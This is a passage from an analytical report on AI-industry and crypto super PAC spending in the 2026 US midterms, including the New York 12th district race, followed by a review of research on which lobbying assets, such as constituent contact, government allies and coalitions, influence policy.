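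Public First, which launched a few months later, wants stronger safeguards. It opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws unless adequate federal safeguards replace them. Its super PACs are Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the related nonprofit, Public First Action, saying that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026), but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that the company bars the use of its money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to Public First PAC, according to *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026).

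The money in both networks is hard to trace. Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that $15.4 million of it came from Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. On the other side, Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that Think Big and American Mission paid suppliers through shell companies to hide what they were buying. The complaint went to the Federal Election Commission, which did not have enough members to rule on it.

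The early primaries went well for both networks. By about mid-April, AI super PACs had spent $11.7 million, and Transformer (2026) reported that candidates they backed had won House primaries in Illinois, North Carolina, Georgia and two Texas districts. The one clear loser was Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, for whom Think Big spent $1.4 million. Some of the winners would have won anyway. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, for whom Public First's Democratic arm spent $1.6 million, was already in Congress.

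### New York's 12th district

The two networks opposed each other directly in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat on 23 June. Leading the Future targeted Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, as a warning to others. Its advertisements contained little about AI and focused on his former job at Palantir, a data company he said he had quit over its work for the immigration authorities.

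Public First's money came later. By 19 February Think Big, a super PAC in Leading the Future's network, had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, was about to spend its first $450,000 supporting him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Two weeks before the vote, Think Big had still spent more. Its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), dated 10 June, gives a running total of $6.5 million, while Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) from the same day gives $3.9 million. Jobs and Democracy PAC then spent about another $11 million in the last two weeks, roughly three quarters of its total for the race. Spending late was reasonable because the effect of advertising fades within days, but so much advertising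 in so short a time must have reached many of the same people repeatedly.

#### How much the groups spent

Published totals for the race range from $21 million to $27 million. Sledge, using federal records, found that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores. Spending in filings up to 1 December totals $23.2 million. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) lists $8.16 million against him, and the tracker's page for Jobs and Democracy PAC lists $15.03 million for him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives $8 million against him and $19 million for him.

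The $27 million is the easiest figure to explain, because it includes every group that backed Bores. One was You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor who had pledged $3.5 million. Dream NYC, whose largest donor works at Anthropic, had spent about $580,000 by early June, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, spent at least $285,000 in the last week. Together with the $15 million, these come to about $19.4 million if Larsen paid everything he had pledged.

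The gap between $21.3 million and $23.2 million is harder to explain, since both figures cover the same two networks. It probably results from how committees file. They must report large late purchases within 24 or 48 hours and again in their regular accounts, and they may amend either report. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* (2026), a database of these reports, lists six digital advertising purchases by Jobs and Democracy PAC at $294,142 each between 15 and 17 June, and five at $114,285 each on 16 June. An analyst who treats some of these as duplicate reports of one purchase gets a lower total than one who counts every entry.

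The higher figure fits the committee's accounts better. Jobs and Democracy PAC reported spending $20.1 million by the end of September, including $18.5 million in independent expenditures for and against candidates. That leaves $1.6 million for salaries, polling and other costs. If $1.9 million of the Bores purchases were duplicates, those other costs would be about $3.5 million, a lot for a committee that supported or opposed six candidates. The best estimate is therefore about $23 million for the two networks and about $27 million for all the AI groups.

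#### What the money achieved

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, who won with 39 percent of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a pause on building data centres, and on election night he told both AI camps that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. In terms of the formula above, *a* − *b* was close to zero, so neither network had much to gain in votes on AI policy from deciding the race. Leading the Future helped defeat one supporter of AI regulation, but another won. Public First spent $15 million backing the act's author against one of its co-sponsors.

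About twice as much AI money went to supporting Bores as to opposing him. But the former mayor Michael Bloomberg also gave $10 million to help Lasher. Adding that to the money spent attacking Bores brings the two sides to about $18 million and $19 million, so Bores lost a race in which funding was nearly equal.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode, said that Bores had polled in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash to its attacks brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports this without citing a poll to support it.

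Polls from early March don't fit any simple account of how the spending affected the race. By then the network had spent $1.95 million attacking Bores, compared with $600,000 spent supporting him. According to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*, Public First's poll had Bores in first place with 20 percent, while Leading the Future's poll and one for a rival candidate, George Conway, both had him at 11 percent. If the two lower polls were right, the first $2 million of attacks had lifted him by a few points at most, and most of his rise came in the spring. His supporters also spent most of their money then, so the effects of the attacks and the support can't be separated. Lasher, who won, rose even more, from 6 percent in Leading the Future's poll, although the industry did not attack him.

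The claim is more convincing if it means that the attacks mobilised support for Bores. The AI industry's opposition made an assemblyman nationally known and gave donors who cared about AI safety a reason to pick this race. Transformer recorded 56 contributions to his campaign from Anthropic employees by early June, worth $186,000. OpenAI employees had given $57,500. Bores probably would not have received $19 million of outside support if nobody had attacked him. But the attacks may also have lost him the few thousand votes he needed to win, since persuasion works best in primaries. Both effects could be real, but the election result alone can't confirm that.

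The spending may have been aimed mainly at other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, the head of a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future spends partly to warn politicians not to regulate AI without the industry, and Public First partly to promise them protection if they do. Someone who wants to regulate AI could have drawn either lesson from this race, which brought $8 million of attacks and $15 million of help.

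### Retreat and the general election

The networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, more than two fifths of it on Bores. After that they became cautious. A few days before the general election, Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

The Brockmans were supposed to give a second $25 million to a super PAC in early 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give more, because the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction" for them. Ten days earlier OpenAI had said that no outside political group spoke for it. The following month some OpenAI staff pledged a joint gift of over $200,000 to a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.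 In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Altman's remark carries some weight because it goes against the interests of people close to him, but OpenAI also had good reason to distance itself from an unpopular group. Brockman's stated reason was the trouble the gift caused inside the company, and he did not say the money had failed. Lobbying rarely leads a company's own engineers to fund the other side.

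AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, according to Tech Influence Watch figures cited by Stan. Among competitive general-election races, they spent the most on South Carolina's Senate race, where they backed the Republican, Darline Graham. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. White reports nearly $4.1 million in AI money behind Graham, while Stan reports $4.8 million. Late filings may account for the difference, since White wrote the day after the election and Stan a day later.

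On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In theory, ballot measures gave a campaign for data centres its best chance, because voters had no party label to follow, but the results were too lopsided for better advertising to have changed much. The places that voted aren't a fair sample of the country, because a place usually holds such a vote only after opponents have organised to demand one.

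Opposing the industry didn't necessarily end a Republican's career either. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state legislator, had sponsored an AI transparency bill that the White House pressed him to drop. He campaigned for the state Senate against money from AI super PACs and "tech oligarchs", as Axios paraphrased it, and won his primary in June. His win shows that a Republican state legislator could survive pressure from a president of his own party, but not whether a member of Congress could survive $8 million of advertising against him.

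#### Crypto's second election

Crypto groups spent about $170 million in 2026, more than twice as much as AI groups. Of that, $64 million went to Ohio, where Sherrod Brown beat the Republican, Jon Husted, in a special Senate election.

The industry spent about $40 million against Brown in Ohio in 2024, when he lost, and $64 million against him in 2026, when he won. The biggest change was in the national mood, which favoured Republicans in 2024 and Democrats in 2026. The results therefore don't show that the extra $24 million helped Brown, or that the earlier spending caused his defeat, for which Fairshake had taken credit.

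The crypto industry did better in primaries than in general elections. Of the $48.5 million that crypto super PACs spent in competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million, or nearly two thirds, backed winners. In competitive general-election races, Fairshake won only in Nebraska, at a cost of $13.5 million, and lost three others on which crypto groups had spent $58.6 million. This contrast fits the persuasion research, but it is weak evidence because a group can wait for primary polls before choosing whom to support. The industry also lost some expensive primaries. It spent $10.3 million trying to stop Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate race, and she won both her primary and the seat.

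### Why win rates mislead

Fairshake told an industry newsletter that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent. White sorted the races by how close they were and found that it had won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and ten of the 18 that were competitive. (Her count comes to 84 of 92, presumably because of how she classed a couple of races.)

A group whose money had no effect could report nearly the same win rate. Suppose the favourites would each have won 99 percent of the time anyway and the other races were coin tosses. The expected number of wins is 74 × 0.99 + 18 × 0.5, or about 82 out of 92, which is 89 percent. The group could bring the rate close to 99 percent by backing enough additional safe seats. In the actual record, only the competitive races give any evidence of whether the money had an effect, and ten wins out of 18 is about what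 coin tosses would produce. With so few races, that result is also compatible with a true win rate of anything from about 31 to 78 percent.

Spending on safe seats may still buy access to members of Congress. Besides attacking Bores, Think Big supported 16 Democrats, 11 of whom were already in Congress. Several, such as Ritchie Torres and Joe Morelle of New York, hold seats that a Republican has almost no chance of winning. A grateful member may take the group's calls, as the CREDO experiment would suggest, but the win rate doesn't measure that access.

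Losses can also be misleading evidence of the money's influence. By the morning after the election, crypto and AI groups had backed the loser in nine of the 12 competitive races called, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. All nine losers were Republicans. Democrats took Republican-held Senate seats in Ohio, South Carolina, Iowa, Texas, Maine and Kansas that night, so the nine losses are closer to one event than to nine separate tests of the money's effect. In a good year for Republicans, the same advertisements could have been followed by nine wins.

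The national swing also made Public First look more effective. The group spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado who lost to the Democrat Manny Rutinel. Most Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. The candidate Public First supported in an Alabama district also lost, although the state had redrawn the district to favour his party.

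A better test would measure how far each candidate's result differed from what polls, the district's past votes and the national swing predicted, and whether the difference grew with the spending. The selection effect would remain, since groups spend most where their candidate is in trouble. Husted's defeat in Ohio shows that $64 million was not enough to overcome a bad year for Republicans, which a senator wondering whether to fear Fairshake would want to know. It doesn't show that the money was useless in persuading voters, because he might have lost by more without it.

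### What the new Congress's votes could show

White argues that much of Fairshake's leverage came from legislators' fear of it, and that they now have less to fear. Votes in the Congress that meets in January 2027 could partly test this. Eighteen Democratic senators voted for the GENIUS Act soon after Brown's defeat, and most of them will still be in office. If they voted out of fear, then now that Brown has beaten the industry, some should vote against it on a comparable bill. If they voted out of conviction, or because the bill was harmless to them, their votes should change little.

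The comparison has to follow the same members, because the election replaced many of the others, and it should separate them by the kind of race they face. Crypto money did best in primaries, so a Democrat in a safe seat who expects a primary challenger has more reason to be careful than one who worries mainly about the general election. A drop in support concentrated in the second group would be good evidence of deterrence, since a general change of opinion about crypto should show up in both groups. However, a new bill will differ from the old one, and Democrats who now control the agenda can write it to suit themselves.

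For AI, the obvious vote to study would be one on preemption, which Leading the Future wants and Trahan's proposal would limit. Comparing the members Leading the Future supported with those it ignored would mislead, because it chose people who already leaned its way. The test should be whether a member's position changed after the money arrived, but many members had never taken a position. Public First's spending complicates this further. If a member expects attacks from one network and help from the other, the two pressures may offset each other, so an unchanged vote would not show that either had no effect.

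Fear of such spending may also affect legislators before any vote. If a legislator saw what happened to Bores and decided against writing an AI bill, the voting record would not show it. Counts of who introduces and co-sponsors AI bills, in state legislatures as well as in Congress, would capture some of this effect. Bores warned that the spending against him would deter lawmakers at both levels. State legislators passed the AI safety laws in California and New York, and some of them may want to run for higher office.

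## Influence that does not depend on spending

Sherrod Brown won his seat in 2026 despite $64 million of crypto money spent against him, largely because the national mood had turned against Republicans, which no group had paid for. Many things that decide policy don't appear in a budget, such as a committee chair who already wants the same law, or voters willing to phone their legislator. Money can help create some of these assets. For example, a campaign that pays careful researchers for ten years may earn a reputation for honesty, though it can't buy one directly.

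### Government allies

The team that studied 98 issues found that support from committee leaders and senior officials predicted success better than money did. To learn why an official takes up one cause out of the dozens she agrees with, Mahoney and Baumgartner (2014) returned to the team's data in *Partners in Advocacy*. For each of the 214 sides in those issues, they counted the officials whom other participants recognised as leading advocates, excluding any who had only signed a letter or issued a press release. They then tested which features of a side were associated with a higher count.

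| Feature of the side | Difference in the number of official allies |
|---|---|
| Combined resources higher by one standard deviation | +46% |
| White House on the side | +77% |
| Democratic leaders in Congress on the side | +96% |
| Republican leaders in Congress on the side | +85% |
| 100 more news stories about the issue | −5% |

Their explanation is that officials want to be on the winning side. An official has time to lead on only a few issues, so she picks ones where powerful people and well-funded groups are already at work. She tends to avoid issues with a lot of press coverage, perhaps because coverage is a sign of controversy.

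A single organisation's lobbying budget or PAC did not predict how many allies it had. Half the groups had spent less than $60,000 on lobbying, but most belonged to sides that had spent far more. In the fight over a patients' bill of rights, opponents reported spending $41 million on lobbying across all subjects and supporters $20 million, but the biggest spender on either side, the American Medical Association, supported the bill.

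The study can't show who moved first, because the team didn't record when each participant joined. Many lobbyists may join an issue after a Senate leader adopts it. Based on their interviews, Mahoney and Baumgartner think groups usually came first. The count of allies may also include the White House and party leaders. If so, part of their measured effect would come simply from counting them.

How much allies help is uncertain too. Mahoney and Baumgartner, citing the team's book, write that the side with more high-level allies won 78 percent of the time. The team's 2007 paper gave 45 percent for what looks like the same comparison. A gap this large between two versions of one data set must come from a small number of issues or debatable coding, so the advantage found for mid-level allies is the more reliable result.

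One standard deviation in combined resources corresponds to about $7.6 million of lobbying spending, along with the lobbyists and PAC money that usually go with it. Money can therefore attract allies, but few groups have enough of it on their own. A small group does better by joining a large side or finding officials who already agree with it. *Party Collaboration as a Route to Advocacy Success*, which covers 478 advocates in five countries, found that working with political parties did not by itself make advocates more successful, but having powerful parties already on their side did. Organising friendly officials can be cheap. One lobbyist told Mahoney and Baumgartner's team about a water infrastructure caucus that signed up more than 80 members of Congress, including the leaders of the relevant subcommittees.

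### Public opinion

Groups seem to win more often when the public agrees with them. In *With a little help from the people*, Rasmussen, Mader and Reher (2017) compared what advocates wanted, as recorded in news reports, with what governments did on 50 issues from opinion surveys in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Public support was generally associated with success, but not for some of the lobbies that people fear most. De Bruycker found that both public opinion and economic resources raised groups' success on six EU climate issues.

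Both studies measure whether groups got what they wanted, so a group that agrees with public opinion can count as successful even if it did nothing. They also leave out issues too obscure for pollsters or journalists to notice. Gilens and Page found that in the United States, public support is often not enough to change policy.

#### Polls on AI in 2026

American opinion on AI is now fairly negative. In July 2026, 63 percent of voters were more concerned than excited about AI, and 14 percent were more excited than concerned, according to Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026). Opposition to data centres rose very quickly, from 42 percent in December 2025 to 63 percent in July. It was highest among people with postgraduate degrees, at 79 percent, and lowest among those whose education ended with high school, at 37 percent.

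Polls appear to contradict each other on whether data centres affect elections. In exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), over half of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote. But in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, which leaves about three in ten for everything else. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities. In a survey covered in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

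Most of the difference comes from the questions, since a voter can call five things a major factor but can name only one as most important. Neither question measures how many people would switch candidates over AI, which is what a legislator wants to know. The nearest evidence is how people voted. CBS News found that most voters who opposed a local data centre chose Democrats, but that could simply mean Democrats dislike data centres more. Most Republicans opposed one too, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. Voters also did not clearly see either party as the one to deal with the problem. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that Republicans had a small lead over Democrats in September on which party people trusted with AI.

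So far, AI seems to have led few voters to switch parties. Where the question stood alone on the ballot, data centres lost 40 of 41 votes. Having public opinion on one's side therefore helps a lot in local referendums and perhaps in primaries, but less in a general election.

Money has had little success in creating public concern. The effect of an advertisement fades within days or weeks, and opposition to data centres rose by 21 points over a period of months while AI investors were spending heavily on politics (though mostly to promote or attack candidates). Opponents of data centres didn't need an advertising budget, because people can see a proposed building, a higher electricity bill or a water shortage for themselves. People worried about catastrophic risk don't have such visible examples to point to.

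### Coalitions

When an environmental group and a trade association support the same bill, a legislator learns that voting for it is unlikely to anger either. She would learn less from the support of two trade associations. But such different groups find it harder to agree on what to ask for, and each may have to explain the alliance to its own members.

*When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) tested when the advantages of mixing business and civil society groups in a lobbying coalition outweigh the disadvantages. It covered 122 coalitions on 50 issues in the same five European countries that Rasmussen and colleagues studied. Mixed coalitions had significantly more success than uniform ones on issues where many groups were lobbying, but less success on issues that attracted few lobbyists. Junk suggests that politicians worry about broad support only when an issue is contested, and that partners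 cooperate better under pressure.

Two American studies found a more general benefit from diverse coalitions. *Prioritized Interests* (Lorenz, 2019) collected organisations' positions on over 4,700 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. Committees were more likely to consider a bill if its supporters came from many different industries and causes. Neither large coalitions of similar groups nor coalitions that gave a lot to campaigns had this advantage. Lorenz argues that a committee chair doesn't want to spend time on a bill that will fail later, and a varied list of supporters suggests that it won't. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined comments that organisations signed jointly on nearly 350 federal rules. It found that agencies favoured the recommendations of organisationally diverse coalitions over those of business-dominated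 ones.

Most bills and rules are obscure, so these results seem to conflict with Junk's finding on quiet issues. One possible reason is that the studies measure different stages of policymaking. A varied coalition may get a committee's attention easily but then settle for a compromise that gives each member less of what it wanted. Also, pollsters had asked about even Junk's quiet issues, so those issues may have little in common with an obscure bill in Congress. All three results are correlations, and groups of every kind may hurry to endorse a bill that looks likely to pass.

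Companies can pay the staff who hold a coalition together, and they can use money to recruit members, as the telephone companies did in their campaign against the telephone tax. But officials may discover who paid and discount the coalition's support. A consumer group's signature is informative because the group could have refused to sign, and a refusal is harder to imagine if a company funds the group. The coalition that defeated the ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 was hard to dismiss this way, because officials had little reason to think that one funder was behind Republican governors, country musicians and child safety groups.

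### Constituents

Most evidence in this field is correlational, but researchers have run experiments on whether legislators respond to the people they represent. Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University ran the first with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) reports that Bergan randomly assigned 120 of the state's legislators either to receive emails from the bill's supporters, sent through the coalition's software, or to receive none. The emails raised support on critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points, according to Michigan State University's *Ask the expert*.

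A 20-point effect is enormous for roughly three emails per legislator. But New Hampshire is unusual because each legislator represents only about 3,000 people, and three emails may be more than a legislator there normally gets on a bill. With only 60 legislators in each group and opinion evenly split, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about nine points, so the true effect could be much smaller.

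Bergan and his colleague Rick Cole then tested phone calls in Michigan, on a 2011 bill that required schools to adopt rules against bullying. In *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, Bergan (2015) reports that legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. The target was 22, 33 or 65 calls per legislator, and the number made no visible difference. Bergan suggests that even a handful of calls is unusual for a state legislator. He expects smaller effects on famous or partisan issues, because the bullying bill had little press coverage and no clear party line.

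Lobbyists can't easily replace constituents. Camp and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Yan in which a call from an interest group's own employee did not increase state legislators' support for its bill, while there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. Public pressure works less well on agencies. *Policy Influence*, a study of public campaigns aimed at US agencies, found little sign that they directly raised a coalition's success, though groups may choose to campaign in the fights they expect to lose, which could hide an effect.

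Money can generate messages from constituents. In Michigan, a consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short description of a bill, and connected those who agreed directly to their legislator's office. The opinions were real, but the firm prompted people to express them. *Writing Your Representatives* uses two experiments to estimate the cost of changing the outcome of a vote, most of which is the value of volunteers' time. The median estimate is $440,000 and 17,000 messages for Michigan's legislature, and $58 million and 2.2 million messages for Congress.

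The Michigan estimate may be the right order of magnitude, but the federal one is little more than a guess. It takes results from two state legislatures and scales them up for population and for the extra attention Congress gets. It also assumes that each message adds a little, while the Michigan experiment suggests that the effect stops growing early. The 2.2 million messages come to about 4,100 for each member of Congress. Members were already getting 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013, so a month of heavier mail is ordinary for them.

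### Expertise and trust

Anyone can send an official a report. Whether she should believe it depends on how likely the sender would be to say the same thing if it were false. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new AI model is dangerous, and a campaign group warns her that it is. She expects that the group would issue the warning 90 percent of the time if the model were dangerous and 60 percent of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply her odds of 1 to 4 by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the chance to 27 percent.

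Now suppose the warning comes from a researcher whose career would suffer badly from a false alarm. This researcher is more cautious and would speak up only 60 percent of the time if the danger were real, but just 6 percent of the time if it weren't. The odds rise by a factor of 10, and the official's estimate goes to 71 percent. The researcher is more persuasive because a mistake would be expensive, so the value of a reputation comes from the possibility of losing it. (A lobbyist who works with the same committee for twenty years has a reputation to lose as well, and this is one reason why lobbyists seldom lie to their regular contacts.)

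People also believe a source more when it speaks against its own interest. Magee describes an experiment by Adam Berinsky on the rumour that President Obama's health care law would set up "death panels". The experiment divided about 1,600 people into five groups.

| What people read | Support for the law |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the rumour | 51% |
| The rumour | 42% |
| The rumour and a nonpartisan correction | 46% |
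| The rumour and a correction by a Republican | 48% |
| The rumour and a correction by a Democrat | 37% |

Republicans opposed the law, so a Republican who defended it against the rumour had no obvious motive to mislead. With about 320 people in each group, the two-point gap between the Republican and the nonpartisan source could easily be due to chance, but the 11-point gap between the Republican and the Democrat probably isn't. The subjects were ordinary people, not legislators. In the closest test on legislators, Camp and colleagues' briefings on veterans' bills, the nonpartisan staff member had only a small advantage, which could be due to chance.

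In another experiment, Bergan, Hillary Shulman and Dustin Carnahan asked elected local officials to rate a constituent who had written about the minimum wage. Officials gave lower ratings to a constituent who disagreed with them, on every quality from understanding to sincerity. When the constituent summarised and cited a study, officials were more likely to think the constituent understood the issue, and their other ratings didn't fall. The experiment measured officials' opinions of the constituent, not whether they changed their own position.

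Researchers can therefore gain some political influence by reporting inconvenient results. If a safety organisation sometimes publishes evidence that a danger is smaller than it feared, officials have a reason to take its next warning seriously. An organisation that has never found a model safe is in the same position as the campaign group in the example.

People who leave AI companies can be credible for a different reason: they may lose something by speaking. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company's exit papers included a promise never to criticise it, and staff who didn't sign stood to lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the press reported the terms, OpenAI released former staff from the promise and said it would not take back anyone's shares. His willingness to lose so much money was good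 evidence that he believed what he said about the company's attitude to risk, but weaker evidence that he was right.

This kind of credibility also fades. Former employees know less about a company's models each month, and some take jobs in advocacy or at a competitor, which gives them a new stake in the argument. The company can also truthfully reply that most of its staff have stayed.

Money can buy expertise and the computing power to run tests. It is much less able to buy trust, because when a funder has a known opinion, there is a greater chance that the researcher would have reported the same thing whatever the evidence showed. A fixed grant that the funder can't withdraw reduces this problem, but building a record that officials can check still takes years.

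### Timing

Most proposals fail because nobody has time for them. Members of Congress introduce about 8,000 bills in a typical two-year term and pass some 400, according to Derewicz's *In the lobbies of congress, money matters*. Bills on 47 of the 98 issues in Baumgartner and colleagues' study never reached the floor of either chamber. One of these bills, which would have required hearing tests for all newborns, had no active opponents.

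The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of how proposals escape this queue in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a book based on interviews with federal officials and people around them in the late 1970s. Kingdon describes three largely separate processes. Problems come to officials' attention through disasters, statistics or complaints. Specialists develop and refine solutions, often for years before anyone asks. Politics changes through elections and shifts in the national mood. A law becomes possible when all three line up, which Kingdon calls a policy window. Windows close quickly, as officials run out of time or the public loses interest. There is rarely time to write a good proposal after one opens, so the people who benefit are those who already have one.

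The EU's AI Act is a good example. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal covered particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and had no rules for general-purpose models. Over the next year and a half, some advocacy groups and member governments argued for adding them, and drafts circulated in Brussels with little public notice. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which brought general-purpose AI to politicians' attention while the law was still open for amendment. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for duties on the developers of such models, and the final Act has a chapter on general-purpose models.

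Parliament would probably have added some rules after ChatGPT even if nobody had prepared. The earlier work had more effect on how quickly Parliament could act and what the rules contained than on whether it acted. A common difficulty with Kingdon's idea of a policy window is that a window is easy to spot after a law has passed, but nobody has a reliable way to identify one beforehand. The idea is therefore more useful as a description than as a theory that evidence could refute.

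Money usually can't create an opportunity to pass a bill, but it can keep three or four specialists employed until one arises. That costs little compared with campaigning for the bill too early. Companies can also keep specialists on staff, and they often have model bills ready.

### What industry has besides money

#### Investment and jobs

An official who wants a company's factory will consider the company's interests before writing a rule, even if its lobbyists never call. This structural power is hard to study because it leaves no record of contact. A 2014 comparison of bank rescues by Culpepper and Raphael Reinke is one of the better attempts. In the 2008 financial crisis, the US government made its largest banks accept public money, including healthy ones that didn't want it. The British government could not get HSBC to do the same. HSBC earned most of its profits abroad and could defy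 its home government, while the American banks depended on the American market and its regulators. Two countries make a small sample, but the comparison suggests that a company's power depends more on whether it could do without operating in a country than on its size.

By this test, AI companies have less structural power over a large market than they claim. OpenAI warned that SB 1047 could drive talent out of California. Scott Wiener replied that moving would not avoid the bill, since it applied to any developer doing business in the state. Governor Newsom nevertheless noted in his veto message that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He seems to have cared about these companies whether or not the threat to leave was realistic.

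A company's influence also depends on which official decides. Data centres bring a lot of investment to the country but relatively few permanent jobs to the towns that host them, and those towns get the noise and the demand for water. *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm elections* (Levy, 2026) describes local opposition disrupting the building plans of the world's richest companies while President Trump defended them. A president who wants growth can judge a project differently from a county board that answers to the neighbours.

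Only companies can really buy this asset, and they mostly do so for profit rather than for political reasons. They gain the influence as a side effect of investing.

#### Technical knowledge

Regulators need to know what an AI model can do, what a test would cost and whether a safeguard works, and the developer usually knows first. The best evidence on the effect of this knowledge gap comes from Hertel-Fernandez's study of state legislatures, where members with less time and staff passed more of ALEC's model bills. Baumgartner makes the same point about Congress in Derewicz's article, saying that Senator Ted Kennedy's long-serving health staff were as expert as the insurers' lobbyists and that other offices took their proposals seriously for that reason.

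Governments can acquire technical knowledge of AI models more easily than the other assets described here, by hiring and retaining their own testing staff. This would weaken industry's advantage without restricting anyone's lobbying. Governments would still lack some of the knowledge unless companies had to share it, because outside testers see the finished model but not the experiments that led to it.

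#### Competition with China

AI companies often argue that regulation will let China win. The argument costs nothing to make, and it links a company's interest to something officials of both parties already want. In Utah, Representative Blake Moore faced a primary challenger who attacked his position on a huge proposed data centre. Axios reports that Moore stressed the importance of data centres to national security, called for local people to have a say, and won.

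The argument about competition with China holds against a particular rule only if the rule slows American developers noticeably, Chinese developers continue at full speed, and staying ahead matters more than the harm the rule would prevent. The argument is weak against SB 53, because a duty to publish a safety plan slows hardly anyone. It is stronger against a rule that could delay a release for months. China also regulates its own developers. Since 2023, it has required chatbots that could influence public opinion to go through a government security assessment before launch.

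The record suggests that the argument is useful but not decisive. Supporters of the ten-year ban on state AI laws relied on it and lost. In the dispute over chips, Nvidia used it to defend its sales to China, and Nvidia's critics used it to oppose those sales. An argument that can support either policy gives officials a respectable reason for their choice, but it may do little to determine what they choose.

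### Which assets have the best evidence

| Rank | Asset | Best evidence | Can money create it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constituent contact | Two randomised experiments on real votes, both in state legislatures | Yes, up to a point |
| 2 | Government allies | Random sample of 98 issues, but unclear who moved first | Only when a side pools it |
| 3 | Diverse coalitions | Thousands of bills and hundreds of rules, with mixed results on quiet issues | Partly |
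| 4 | Public opinion | 50 issues in five countries | Very little |
| 5 | Trust and expertise | Experiments on voters and on officials' impressions, with weak results on legislators' positions | Expertise yes, trust slowly |
| 6 | Technical knowledge | One year of state laws | Yes, including by governments |
| 7 | Structural power | Comparisons of a few cases | Only through real investment |
| 8 | Timing | Interviews and case histories | It can pay for the waiting |
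| 9 | The China argument | Individual fights, with results in both directions | It needs none |

Constituent contact ranks first because it is the only asset that researchers randomly assigned and then found to change how legislators voted. The order of the next three is a judgement. Someone who cares more about the number of cases than about random sampling would put coalitions above allies. Ranks five to nine are even less certain, and structural power could well rank higher if it were easier to observe.

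The ranking also reflects the strength of the evidence, not the size of each effect. Three emails changed votes on a smoking bill in New Hampshire, but a president who wants a law can change the outcome of almost any fight. Ranked by importance, allies would probably come first and constituent contact somewhere in the middle, though that ranking is also a judgement.

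## AI safety advocacy against industry lobbying

Building trust, finding government allies and waiting for the right moment cost far less than an election campaign, but they still require paid staff. Groups that campaign for rules on the most advanced AI had little money for this until 2026, when their donations grew very quickly. They still face companies with much larger budgets, though some companies partly agree with them.

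### What the companies spend

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, more than any other large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), by Issue One, which campaigns for political reform, breaks down the previous quarter's spending by company.

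| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| ByteDance and TikTok's US company | $1.88 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

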